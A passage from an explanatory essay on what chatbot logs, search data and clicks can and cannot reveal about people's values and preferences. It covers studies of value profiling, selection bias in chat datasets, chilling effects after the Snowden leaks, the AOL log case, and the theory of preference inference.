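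The treatment of conversations that don't touch on a value can change a person's score a lot. Say Ana and her mother have ten conversations, and Ana shows strong respect for tradition in two of them and doesn't touch on it in the other eight. Leaving out the eight gives a score of 5. Rating them 1 gives (2 × 5 + 8 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.8, which would mean that she mostly rejects tradition.

The system also gives more weight to revealing conversations:

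weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × I/100) × C/100

I is the model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how much the conversation reveals about the person's values in general, and C is its confidence in its rating for the specific value. If C is the same, an exchange of greetings with an I of 0 counts a fifth as much as the most revealing conversation.

### One person, several profiles

Value Faces produces a separate value profile for each of a person's relationships. Eighteen people, mostly students, contributed 79 message histories. To test whether the profiles differed consistently, Koo and colleagues built them from 70% of the conversations and had a program match the remaining conversations to relationships using only their value ratings. The program was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing.

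The program may partly have been recognising topics. One man scored high on achievement in a group chat about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he put this down to the topic. Roles also mattered, as another participant scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member.

Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the questions were drawn from the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement would probably be lower for smaller ones. Nobody outside the conversations checked the model's ratings, since that would have meant reading private messages. Participants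 found some errors. The model took a man's joke with his mother literally, and it had no information showing that threatening religious language in another chat came from a running joke about *The Exorcist*.

Koo and colleagues say the "demonstrated values" they measure are not estimates of the values a person holds. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his conversations showed. Another saved anything important for phone calls with his father, so the system had no record of it.

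A profile drawn from someone's chatbot history would describe only how the person comes across with a chatbot, on the subjects they bring to it. The same person might look ambitious if they used the chatbot only for job applications, and devoted to their family if they used it only to plan birthday parties.

### Whose values are in the conversation?

Both of these studies started from Schwartz's list. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead had a model write its own labels. The researchers work at Anthropic and were studying the values its chatbot, Claude, expresses in use more than those of its users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and wrote short labels, such as "intellectual curiosity", for the values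 of both Claude and the user.

The labeling rules differed for Claude and its users. For Claude, a value was any consideration of what is good or right that seemed to guide its reply, even if the reply only implied it. If a user complained that their job didn't match their role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, Claude's reply could be labeled "personal agency". Users got labels only for values they had explicitly stated, partly to protect their privacy. Someone choosing between a resort and a campground who said that a reunion should strengthen "our family bonds" would get a label for family bonds, but not one for including poorer relatives, even if they had mentioned the difference in price.

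| | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Stated or implied values | Explicitly stated values |
| Different labels | 3,307 | 2,483 |
| Labels per conversation (mean) | 4.0 | 1.48 |
| Conversations with no value | 1.4% | 54.9% |
| Most common label | Helpfulness (23.4%) | Authenticity (3.8%) |

Huang and colleagues point out that much of the contrast follows from the rules. The wording of the instructions also matters. A separate prompt asked how Claude had responded to users' values, with "no values" as one possible answer. By that measure, users expressed a value in 64.3% of conversations rather than 45.1%.

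The most common label for users' values was "authenticity", and users most often received it when they were writing marketing content, writing fiction, or preparing career materials. A user who asks Claude for an advert that sounds authentic is describing what the advert should be like. The next most common labels, "efficiency" and "clarity", could also describe a good piece of work. A value applies across many situations, and nobody can tell from one request whether the user would want the same thing elsewhere.

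Claude's labels also varied with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. A few labels, such as "transparency" and "helpfulness", were common in most kinds of task.

It is also hard to separate the user's values from Claude's. When Claude supported a user's values, both were given the same value label about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues didn't record who had raised the value first, so Claude may have repeated the user's value or the user may have adopted Claude's. Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but Huang and colleagues say that the values behind a conversation can't be fully determined from the conversation alone.

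### What users thought but didn't type

A model should be able to identify why someone sent a particular message before it infers what they value in life. Jin and colleagues tested this ability with ThoughtTrace, a collection of chats from 1,058 people and the private notes they wrote about their reasons and reactions. Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of two everyday tasks with one of 20 chatbots, without knowing which one. The collection contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

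The table compares the notes with the users' messages and with the guesses of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the 5-point scale, 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap.

| | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| How well the user's message covered the note | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| How closely the models' guesses matched the note | 2.93 | 2.54 |

To predict a user's reaction, the models had the conversation so far and the user's next message, if there was one, but they still did worse on reactions than on reasons. In one conversation, a user asked how to prepare for a trip and got a standard checklist. Privately, she was nervous about travelling abroad and found the list generic because it ignored the conference she was going to, but her next message only asked for a structured breakdown.

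Most of the notes were only a few words long, which may explain some of the low scores. Newer models may also guess better. But people can send the same message for different reasons, and even a better model can't tell which reason applies if the conversation doesn't contain the fact that decides between them.

The notes seem to contain real information. When the three models predicted a user's next message, adding the notes raised their average similarity score from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. But participants could write notes at any time, so some may have written about a reply after answering it. Such a note could give away the message the models were predicting.

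Most reactions (72.2%) were approving. Users who were unhappy with a reply mostly carried on with the task, so their next message often looked like a satisfied user's. There were about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes, compared with 450 visible in the messages.

The study's design may have inflated this ratio. The tutorial asked participants to note where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, and warned them that the researchers would judge the quality of their notes. Some may have found faults they would otherwise have missed. Jin and colleagues similarly note that people who know they must report their thoughts may exaggerate their preferences, because clear feelings are easier to put into words. The notes also miss anything participants weren't aware of. The participants were paid volunteers, mostly young and well educated.

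The notes also contain little about values. The most common reasons concerned the goal of the task (36.9%), carrying on with it (21.4%), and the user's circumstances and constraints (13.1%). In her note on the draft letter, Ana might write that she wanted it shorter, which is a preference about a letter. Her reason for not wanting to grovel may be closer to a value, but it would appear in the note only if she wrote it down too.

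### Training on private reactions

Jin and colleagues also used the notes to train a model. They took replies that had dissatisfied someone and had a model rewrite them in light of the user's note. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to prefer each rewrite to the original. The method, direct preference optimization, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained other copies on rewrites guided by users' follow-up messages, a technique that a later section covers. They tested all the versions on Arena-Hard, which measures how well models follow instructions:

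| Source of the rewrites | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| Follow-up messages in WildChat | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Follow-up messages in ThoughtTrace | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| Private notes in ThoughtTrace | 47.9% | 48.1% |

Follow-up messages alone produced most of the improvement. After adjusting for style, the notes added 4.5 percentage points over the follow-ups from the same conversations. The notes may have helped by explaining what was wrong with a reply. But they also identified more than twice as many bad replies, so part of the gain may come from having more examples.

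The trained model gives better answers to the standard prompts in Arena-Hard, a general test. The people who wrote the notes had no part in that test, so the result doesn't show that the model has learned what they wanted. To find that out, Jin and colleagues would have to let them compare its answers with the original model's.

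## Whose values do logs capture, and do people change what they type when watched?

Even if a model could infer one person's values perfectly from her chats, a researcher would learn only about that person. Claims about what people in general value also depend on whose conversations are in the data, and on whether those people typed what they would have typed if nobody else could read it.

### From a town to a dataset

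Ana's mother doesn't use chatbots, so no transcript contains her views. Ana's brother, a programmer, uses one all day and produces fifty times as much text as Ana. He would happily sell his chat history to a researcher, while Ana would never hand over what she wrote about her manager. Who uses a service, who uses it most and whose logs reach researchers all affect the result, and their effects multiply:

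messages in the data = people × share who use the service × messages per user × share of users whose logs reach researchers

Suppose a town has 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 over 60. In the younger group, 60% use a chatbot, each user sends 100 messages, and 5% of users donate their logs. In the older group, 20% use it, each user sends 40 messages, and 2% of users donate. The researcher gets 3,000 messages from younger people and 160 from older people. None of the three differences is extreme, but together they mean that younger people write 95% of the messages, even though the two groups are the same size.

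A researcher who knows the donors' ages can give the older ones more weight. But only four of the 1,000 older people donated, and the weighting assumes that they resemble the 996 who didn't. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how much people mind strangers reading their messages.

### Counting messages or counting people

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 5% of them send half the messages. The 50 heavy users send 190 messages each and the other 950 send 10 each, so each group sends 9,500. Suppose also that 80% of the heavy users prefer short answers, but only 20% of the others do. The share who prefer short answers is then

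- over messages: (9,500 × 0.8 + 9,500 × 0.2) ÷ 19,000 = 50%
- over people: (50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 23%

A developer who sampled messages at random would think that half of users prefer short answers, when fewer than a quarter do. In general, the gap between the average over messages and the average over people equals the covariance between how many messages people send and what they want, divided by the average number of messages per person. If heavy and light users want the same things, the gap is zero. The average over messages is right for planning how many computers a service needs, but the average over people is usually better for finding out what its users want.

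Heavy users seem to want different things. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024 and compared their conversations with those in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The table shows the share of conversations on some subjects, as classified by a language model.

| Subject | Copilot users active on 1–10 days | Copilot users active on 26 or more days | WildChat users active on 1–10 days |
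|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The study found little sign that light users are beginners who will become heavy users, which would shrink the skew over time. People who became heavy Copilot users wrote differently from the start, and individuals changed their habits very little. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users.

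Trends in logs can also reflect changes in who uses a product rather than changes in what people want. Between April and September 2024, the share of Copilot tasks that involved generating text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, but most of the increase came from new users with different habits.

### Who is in WildChat?

WildChat's occasional users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* suggests that this is because WildChat's chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Much of the later data also consists of near-identical prompts that appear to be automated. Differences in how the two datasets were processed may explain some of the gap, but it is too large to ignore.

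Nobody knows much about who used WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the service was free, needed no account and lacked the usual limits on use. It may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. These are guesses, and each group would skew the data differently. Zhao and colleagues explain that users had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm a second message before they could chat. This would have put off some people with something private to ask, though others shared sensitive details anyway.

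A few users also supply a surprising amount of the data. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the users in WildChat-4.8M had a single conversation, while 837 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. If all 837 averaged 418 conversations, as the 300 heavy users in the comparison with InVivoGPT did, 0.03% of the users produced about 7% of the conversations. (A "user" here is an internet address, so some of the 837 may be offices or scripts.)

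When a survey and chat logs cover different people, the mismatch in results can look like dishonesty. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people reported much less creative work, sexual role-play and programming than studies of chat logs had found. The paper suggests that this reflects a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Some respondents may well have kept quiet about sexual role-play, but few people are ashamed of programming, so a difference in who was covered is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

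### Who donates their chats?

About 300 people donated roughly 138,000 conversations to InVivoGPT. The most common topics were health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%), which seem closer to everyday concerns than WildChat's code and fiction. Karnam and colleagues, who collected the donations, argue that donated histories are more natural than WildChat, whose users knew in advance that others would read their chats. But they didn't isolate the effect of that knowledge, and the two groups also differed in who they were and which service they used.

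Donors are an unusual group too. Of the 300, 61% were men, 44% were aged 25 to 34, and only four were 65 or older. Half lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries. All came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and they earned $5 for their conversations. The minimum of 100 conversations excluded light users.

The best check would compare donors' chats with those of people who refused to donate, but researchers normally can't see the second group's chats. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran a partial version of this check in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They had ChatGPT histories from 767 Prolific workers and, in July and August 2026, asked them to share their Prolific records as well. Both the 425 who agreed and the 342 who didn't had sent ChatGPT a median of 1.18 messages a day. The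 two groups were also similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country.

This is reassuring about the second request, but all 767 people had already donated their chats. The comparison can't show how they differed from the other 2,117 of the 2,884 people who had qualified for the original study. It also covers how much people used ChatGPT rather than what they said to it. Someone who refuses to donate because of twenty messages about an affair may use ChatGPT as often as everyone else.

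### Surveys that chatbots answer

A survey of human values may partly measure a chatbot's values if people paste the questions into the chatbot and submit its answers. To investigate this flaw, Sehgal and colleagues matched the times of ChatGPT messages with those of 712,930 submissions that 408 weekly ChatGPT users had made to Prolific studies. A language model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the submitted content.

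The chatbot had helped with only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase in over three years. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of these cases. About 55% of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in 180 of all submissions, included help with a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference. The true figure could be higher, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots regularly. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions they assessed, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

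Workers' own accounts were much less accurate. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, gave 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the chat histories showed that 68% of the 408 workers who donated them had used AI this way at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes.

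The donors averaged over 1,700 submissions each, so they may have had more opportunities than the people surveyed. Some of those surveyed may also have forgotten a single question they asked two years earlier. Still, the gap is large, and the list experiment did little to narrow it. Logs were clearly the better evidence here because the question was about what people had done inside the chatbot.

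The same habit can contaminate donated logs. InVivoGPT's donors are also Prolific workers, so when one of them asks ChatGPT about immigration or happiness, the question may have come from a survey.

### Do chats feel private?

Many people treat chatbots as private. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often said they told chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgement. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), some of the people with mental health disorders had told chatbots things they weren't comfortable telling their therapists, and they said little about privacy in their interviews.

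That openness can disappear when people think someone else might read what they type. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share a chatbot account. Some avoided certain topics, toned down intimate messages or wrote more politely because others on the account might see them. Some deliberately left prompts that made them look hard-working. People could be more self-conscious with close friends or siblings than with strangers who split the cost of a subscription. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said using a privacy panel had made them think more about privacy and be more careful about what they typed.

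These studies relied on small groups describing their own behaviour. They suggest that people adjust what they type to suit whoever they think might read the log, but they can't show how many people hold back, or how much. To measure that, researchers have studied an event that made millions of people aware at once that they might be watched.

### Google searches after the Snowden leaks

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described a programme called PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. Almost two years later, 87% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they had heard of the government's surveillance.

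Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends to find out whether people had changed their searches. They tracked 282 terms in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners throughout 2013. Some came from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, some were embarrassing terms that volunteers had suggested, and the rest were Google's top 50 searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, a friend or others. The model in the 2015 version of the paper is

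index = β × (sensitivity × after 6 June) + term effect + country effect + week effect + error

The term and country effects account for some terms and countries having higher figures than others all year. The week effect removes anything that moved all terms together, such as a holiday. β is the extra change in the figures for sensitive terms after the leak.

Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about 2.1 points relative to other terms, on an index that averaged 13. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker summarise it as roughly 10%, but Penney later quoted 5% from their work, so the exact size is uncertain. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell detectably, but only outside the United States. When Marthews and Tucker reran the analysis as if the leak had happened in June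 2012, they found no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

The choice of comparison terms is a weakness because Google's top searches of 2013 include things that became popular during that year. If any of them surged in the autumn, searches for the sensitive terms would seem to fall by comparison. The test on 2012 can't rule this out, because there was no reason for the comparison searches to surge a year early. But searches for the more sensitive terms also fell in the raw figures, so the choice of comparison terms can't easily explain the whole result.

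People may also have taken their sensitive searches elsewhere, but this is unlikely to explain much, since DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic by the end of the year. Widespread fear is harder to reconcile with the ratings, because the Homeland Security list included words such as "agriculture", and its terms averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for how likely they were to get someone in trouble with the government.

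### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, avoided Google's relative index by using Wikipedia's counts of page views. He chose 48 English articles that matched the terrorism terms on the Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. His model was

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after June 2013 + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

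Here β₂ is the sudden change at the time of the leak and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Views fell immediately by about 30%, with no significant change in the trend. But wars in Gaza had caused large spikes in views of the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney excluded that article, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and a monthly gain of about 41,000 views turned into a monthly loss of 26,000. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends heavily on leaving that article out.

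Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that June, so Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with less sensitive ones:

| Articles | Immediate change | After correcting for links between neighbouring months |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (30) | −26% | −25% |
| Security agencies and similar topics (23) | −19% | −7% |
| Infrastructure (34) | −2% | – |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | – |

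Only the terrorism articles showed a statistically significant fall and a significant downward change in trend. Penney concludes that surveillance discouraged people from reading about lawful subjects. But a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another don't prove that the groups differed, and the two falls in the basic model, 26% and 19%, are fairly close. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leak, in which case some of June's fall was a return to normal.

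The finding later became evidence in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the NSA. Penney defended it in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). Salzberg challenged Penney's method in *Salzberg Declaration* and examined the same 48 articles up to November 2018.

Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found a much weaker public reaction in US data on Bing searches, web browsing and the use of privacy tools. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but returned to normal by the second week. Tor, a system that hides what people do online, gained at most 15,000 American users in the first six weeks. The birth of Prince George in July 2013 drew far more searches than anything to do with PRISM.

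This makes it less likely that a large part of the public changed its habits for long. It doesn't contradict the other two studies, because people can avoid reading about bombs without taking any interest in encryption. The three studies are fairly good evidence that some people avoided sensitive topics after the leaks, although most of the sensitive searching and reading continued. None of the studies followed individuals, so they can't show whether a few people stopped completely or many people cut back a little.

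### Searcher number 4417749

Seven years before the Snowden leaks, the internet company AOL showed that search logs could expose people even without their names. In August 2006, it published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers, replacing each customer's name with a number. Every search by the same person carried the same number, so anyone could read that person's searches together.

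Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, traced user number 4417749 in AOL's search logs, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but others had already copied it.

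Arnold had also searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder. The log was enough to identify her, but a reader might have wrongly concluded from it that she was seriously ill. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for worried friends. Someone who fears exposure therefore has reason to worry about readers drawing false conclusions as well as learning the truth.

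### Who can read a chatbot conversation?

*Engagement-Optimized Care* calls chatbot privacy an illusion. Users don't get the legal confidentiality they would have with a doctor or therapist, courts can demand their conversations, and companies' terms allow training on chats. By 2025, OpenAI was training on ordinary users' conversations unless they opted out. In August that year, Anthropic asked Claude users to decide whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days.

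Courts have also ordered access to chat logs. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. That requirement ended in September, but the court then told OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld this decision in January 2026. As the AOL case showed, people who describe their own lives may still be identifiable after their names are removed.

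Bankruptcy may also put a company's promises to its users at risk. Futurism reported in October that Character.AI, whose users' intimate chats Zhang and colleagues studied, had declared bankruptcy (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The next month, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In December the company announced that the sale to the winning bidder will include user data if the court approves, except for the accounts and data of people under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

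### Will people become less candid?

If people hold back when they expect someone to read what they type, every new use of chat logs could make later logs less reliable. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot how to leave a violent partner, and 200 stop asking after reading that a company has sold its users' chats. The logs would appear to show a 20% fall in the problem when only people's willingness to ask had changed. The 200 would probably include many of those with the most to fear. Suh and colleagues suspected something similar when searches about domestic violence fell during the pandemic.

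The idea that people change what they type to chatbots when watched is still conjecture. The evidence from 2013 concerns government surveillance, searches and encyclopedia articles. People may worry less about a company that trains on their chats than about a spy agency, or they may worry more because chats feel more personal.

The trend in InVivoGPT points the other way. Its donors revealed personal data in 35% of their conversations, and disclosure became more common and more varied over time. By mid-2025, most donors had revealed some personal data. But they may have become more open because chatbots became more useful to them, and they might have revealed even more if they had been sure nobody else would read it. They were also willing to sell their chat histories, so they are probably among the people least likely to censor themselves.

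A company could test whether people change what they type when watched by truthfully telling a random group of users that researchers may read their chats, then comparing how often they and other users raise sensitive subjects. Outsiders could apply Penney's method to public chat data from before and after a court order or a sale. Both studies would have to count the people who stopped using the service as well as those who stayed and wrote more carefully.

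## Can questions and clicks reveal preferences even in principle?

Even if a researcher had a log from everyone in a country, and nobody had held anything back, the log would contain only what people typed and clicked. To learn what they wanted, the researcher would have to infer their motives from their behaviour, which requires information the log doesn't contain.

### One search about a vaccine

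Suppose 20% of parents oppose a vaccine and the rest support it, and a parent searches for whether it is safe. Opponents have an obvious reason to make this search, but so does a supporter whose baby has an appointment to get the vaccine. If 3% of opponents and 2% of supporters make the search, then out of 1,000 parents, 6 of the 200 opponents and 16 of the 800 supporters do. The search therefore raises the probability that a parent opposes the vaccine from 20% to about 27% (6 of 22), but most of the parents who make it are still supporters.

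The calculation is an example of Bayes' rule:

P(opposes | searches) = P(searches | opposes) × P(opposes) ÷ P(searches)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. The result depends on how much more often opponents search than supporters do. If 6% of opponents and 1% of supporters search, 12 of the 20 searchers are opponents, and the probability rises to 60%. If both groups search equally often, a search is not evidence either way about the parent's opinion. If most opponents made up their minds years ago and no longer look the subject up, a search is evidence that the parent supports the vaccine.

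A researcher can't tell these situations apart by counting searches. Every row of this table produces 20 searches per 1,000 parents:

| Opponents who search | Supporters who search | Searches per 1,000 parents | Share of searchers who oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 20 | 60% |
| 2% | 2% | 20 | 20% |
| 1% | 2.25% | 20 | 10% |

The researcher also has to get the starting figure of 20% from somewhere, most likely a survey.

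More searches by the same parent may add little evidence. With rates of 3% and 2%, each independent search multiplies the odds of opposition by 1.5, so three would raise the probability to 46%. But if the parent searched again only because the first page was confusing, the second and third searches add almost no evidence.

Researchers could measure the rates by asking a sample of parents for their opinions and their search histories. The results might not stay accurate for long, since a news story about side effects could prompt thousands of supporters to search Google in a day.

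### Behaviour as a noisy choice

AI researchers use Bayes' rule in the same way to infer what people want from what they do. They can't measure a separate rate for every possible action, so they calculate the rates from a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model covers many kinds of behaviour:

P(c | θ) ∝ exp(β × r_θ(c))

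- *c* is the option the person chose from a set of options, *C*.
- θ (theta) is one possible description of what the person wants.
- r_θ(c) is the reward, or how good option *c* is for someone who wants θ.
- β (beta) is how reliably the person picks better options. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, researchers divide exp(β × r_θ) by its sum over every option in *C*. With two options and a β of 1, this is the formula reward models use to predict which response a person will pick.

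Suppose Ana searches for agency pay, sees a recruiter's page and her union's guide, and clicks on the recruiter's page. Suppose also that the page she would rather read has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 2. The chance that she clicks on the recruiter's page is e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%, if she would rather read it, and 12% if she would rather read the guide. A researcher who at first thought either preference equally likely would now be 88% sure that she preferred the recruiter's page.

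Jeon and colleagues apply the model to people who compare two options, demonstrate a task, correct a robot by pushing it, or switch it off. Someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping it to letting it continue. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence of a preference, because somebody chose to line them up.

The method depends on knowing what the options were. If Ana's phone had shown only the recruiter's page, she would have clicked on it whichever page she preferred, so the click would not be evidence of her preference. A researcher who assumed that she had seen both pages would still be 88% sure which one she preferred.

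*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They also ran simulations in which a robot watched a person cross a grid containing lava and tried to work out what the person wanted. In one, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and took a long one that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered avoiding the lava by never going to the goal. It badly misjudged what the person wanted, and performed worse as a result.

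Some such mistakes are harmless. When Freedman and colleagues generated wrong sets of options at random, the typical mistake made no difference to how well the robot performed. They also proved that under certain symmetrical conditions the harmful and helpful mistakes cancel out on average. But in the worst case, the best option the person knows of is the worst one in the robot's model of their choices, so when the person picks it, the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

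Interaction logs rarely establish which options a user was choosing between. A search engine can record which results it displayed, but not which ones the user noticed. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, and instead of accepting it, the user can reword the question, ask a friend or give up.

The formula uses only the product of β and the reward, so behaviour can't show how big each one is. If someone picks the same page 88% of the time, they may have a mild preference and choose carefully, or a strong preference and choose carelessly. The formula would even fit someone who preferred the other page and had a negative β, meaning they tended to pick what they liked less.

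### Separating goals from mistakes

That last possibility is surprisingly hard to rule out, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the cause of a person's behaviour into the person's goals, *R*, and a "planner", *p*, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it.

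Suppose Sam scrolls through a news feed from midnight until one every night. Here are four explanations:

| What Sam wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To get enough sleep | Sensibly by day, but badly when he is tired |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever his goals might be |
| The opposite of everything he does | As badly as possible |

Suppose Sam buys an alarm clock so that he can leave his phone in the kitchen. Most people would conclude that he wants to sleep. But someone who thinks Sam always does exactly what he wants can say that he wanted the clock too, and wanted to scroll on the nights before he bought it. Each explanation can be extended to fit whatever Sam does in any situation, so watching him for longer will never rule any of them out. The proof is that for any goals, there is some planner that turns them into the behaviour the observer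 saw.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. A program for any of the three odd explanations needs only a description of Sam's behaviour and a few extra lines. A program for the sensible explanation also has to specify when his judgement fails and by how much, which takes many detailed facts about his biases. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

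If we reverse both parts of the sensible explanation, Sam wants to be exhausted and is bad at achieving it. This explanation fits just as well, and its program is hardly any longer.

The result has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for their conjecture that sensible explanations are longer but don't prove it. They note that people regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. From this they infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. They hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind, with enough data, would be sufficient to work out the rest.

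One such assumption might be that people usually want what they calmly and repeatedly say they want. If Sam tells his sister over lunch that he wishes he went to bed earlier, that would then support the sensible explanation. His words are still only more behaviour, and he could be lying, but it is much easier to accept that people are usually sincere in such conversations than that Sam is extremely good at getting exactly what he wants.

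Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob is betting as if he has the only hand that could beat it. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is very unlikely to have that hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She would stay in either way, but an observer who could see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would have some evidence of what she wanted.

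Chat transcripts often include people's reasons, which gives them an advantage over clicks. But as ThoughtTrace showed, users leave much of their reasoning out.

### Can one ranking do everything?

In "Rational Fools" (1977), excerpted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a related complaint about economics. Economists often gave each person a single ranking of options and took it to show the person's interests, their welfare, their view of what should be done, and what they would choose. Sen wrote that someone with no use for distinctions among these "must be a bit of a fool".

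The distinctions matter in ordinary cases. Ana might take an extra shift because her ward is short of staff and she thinks helping is right, even though she would be happier at home. A log would show that she chose to work. Someone who took the log as a measure of her welfare would conclude that extra shifts make her better off.

Sen (1993) also argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that researchers can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains this with his example of the last apple on the table. A guest leaves the apple when it is the only one but takes one when there are two. These choices look inconsistent because the guest seems to prefer no apple to an apple, then reverses that preference when a second apple appears.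 They make sense to anyone who knows that it is rude to take the last one.

Revealed preference theory still has serious defenders. According to Hédoin, in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, some argue that Sen's criticism misses its target because the theory never denied that people have motives. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must refer to people's minds to some extent, but only when they describe the options a person is choosing between. If they describe the options properly, they can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. For example, "take the last apple" and "take one of two apples" would be different options, so the guest's choices would be consistent.

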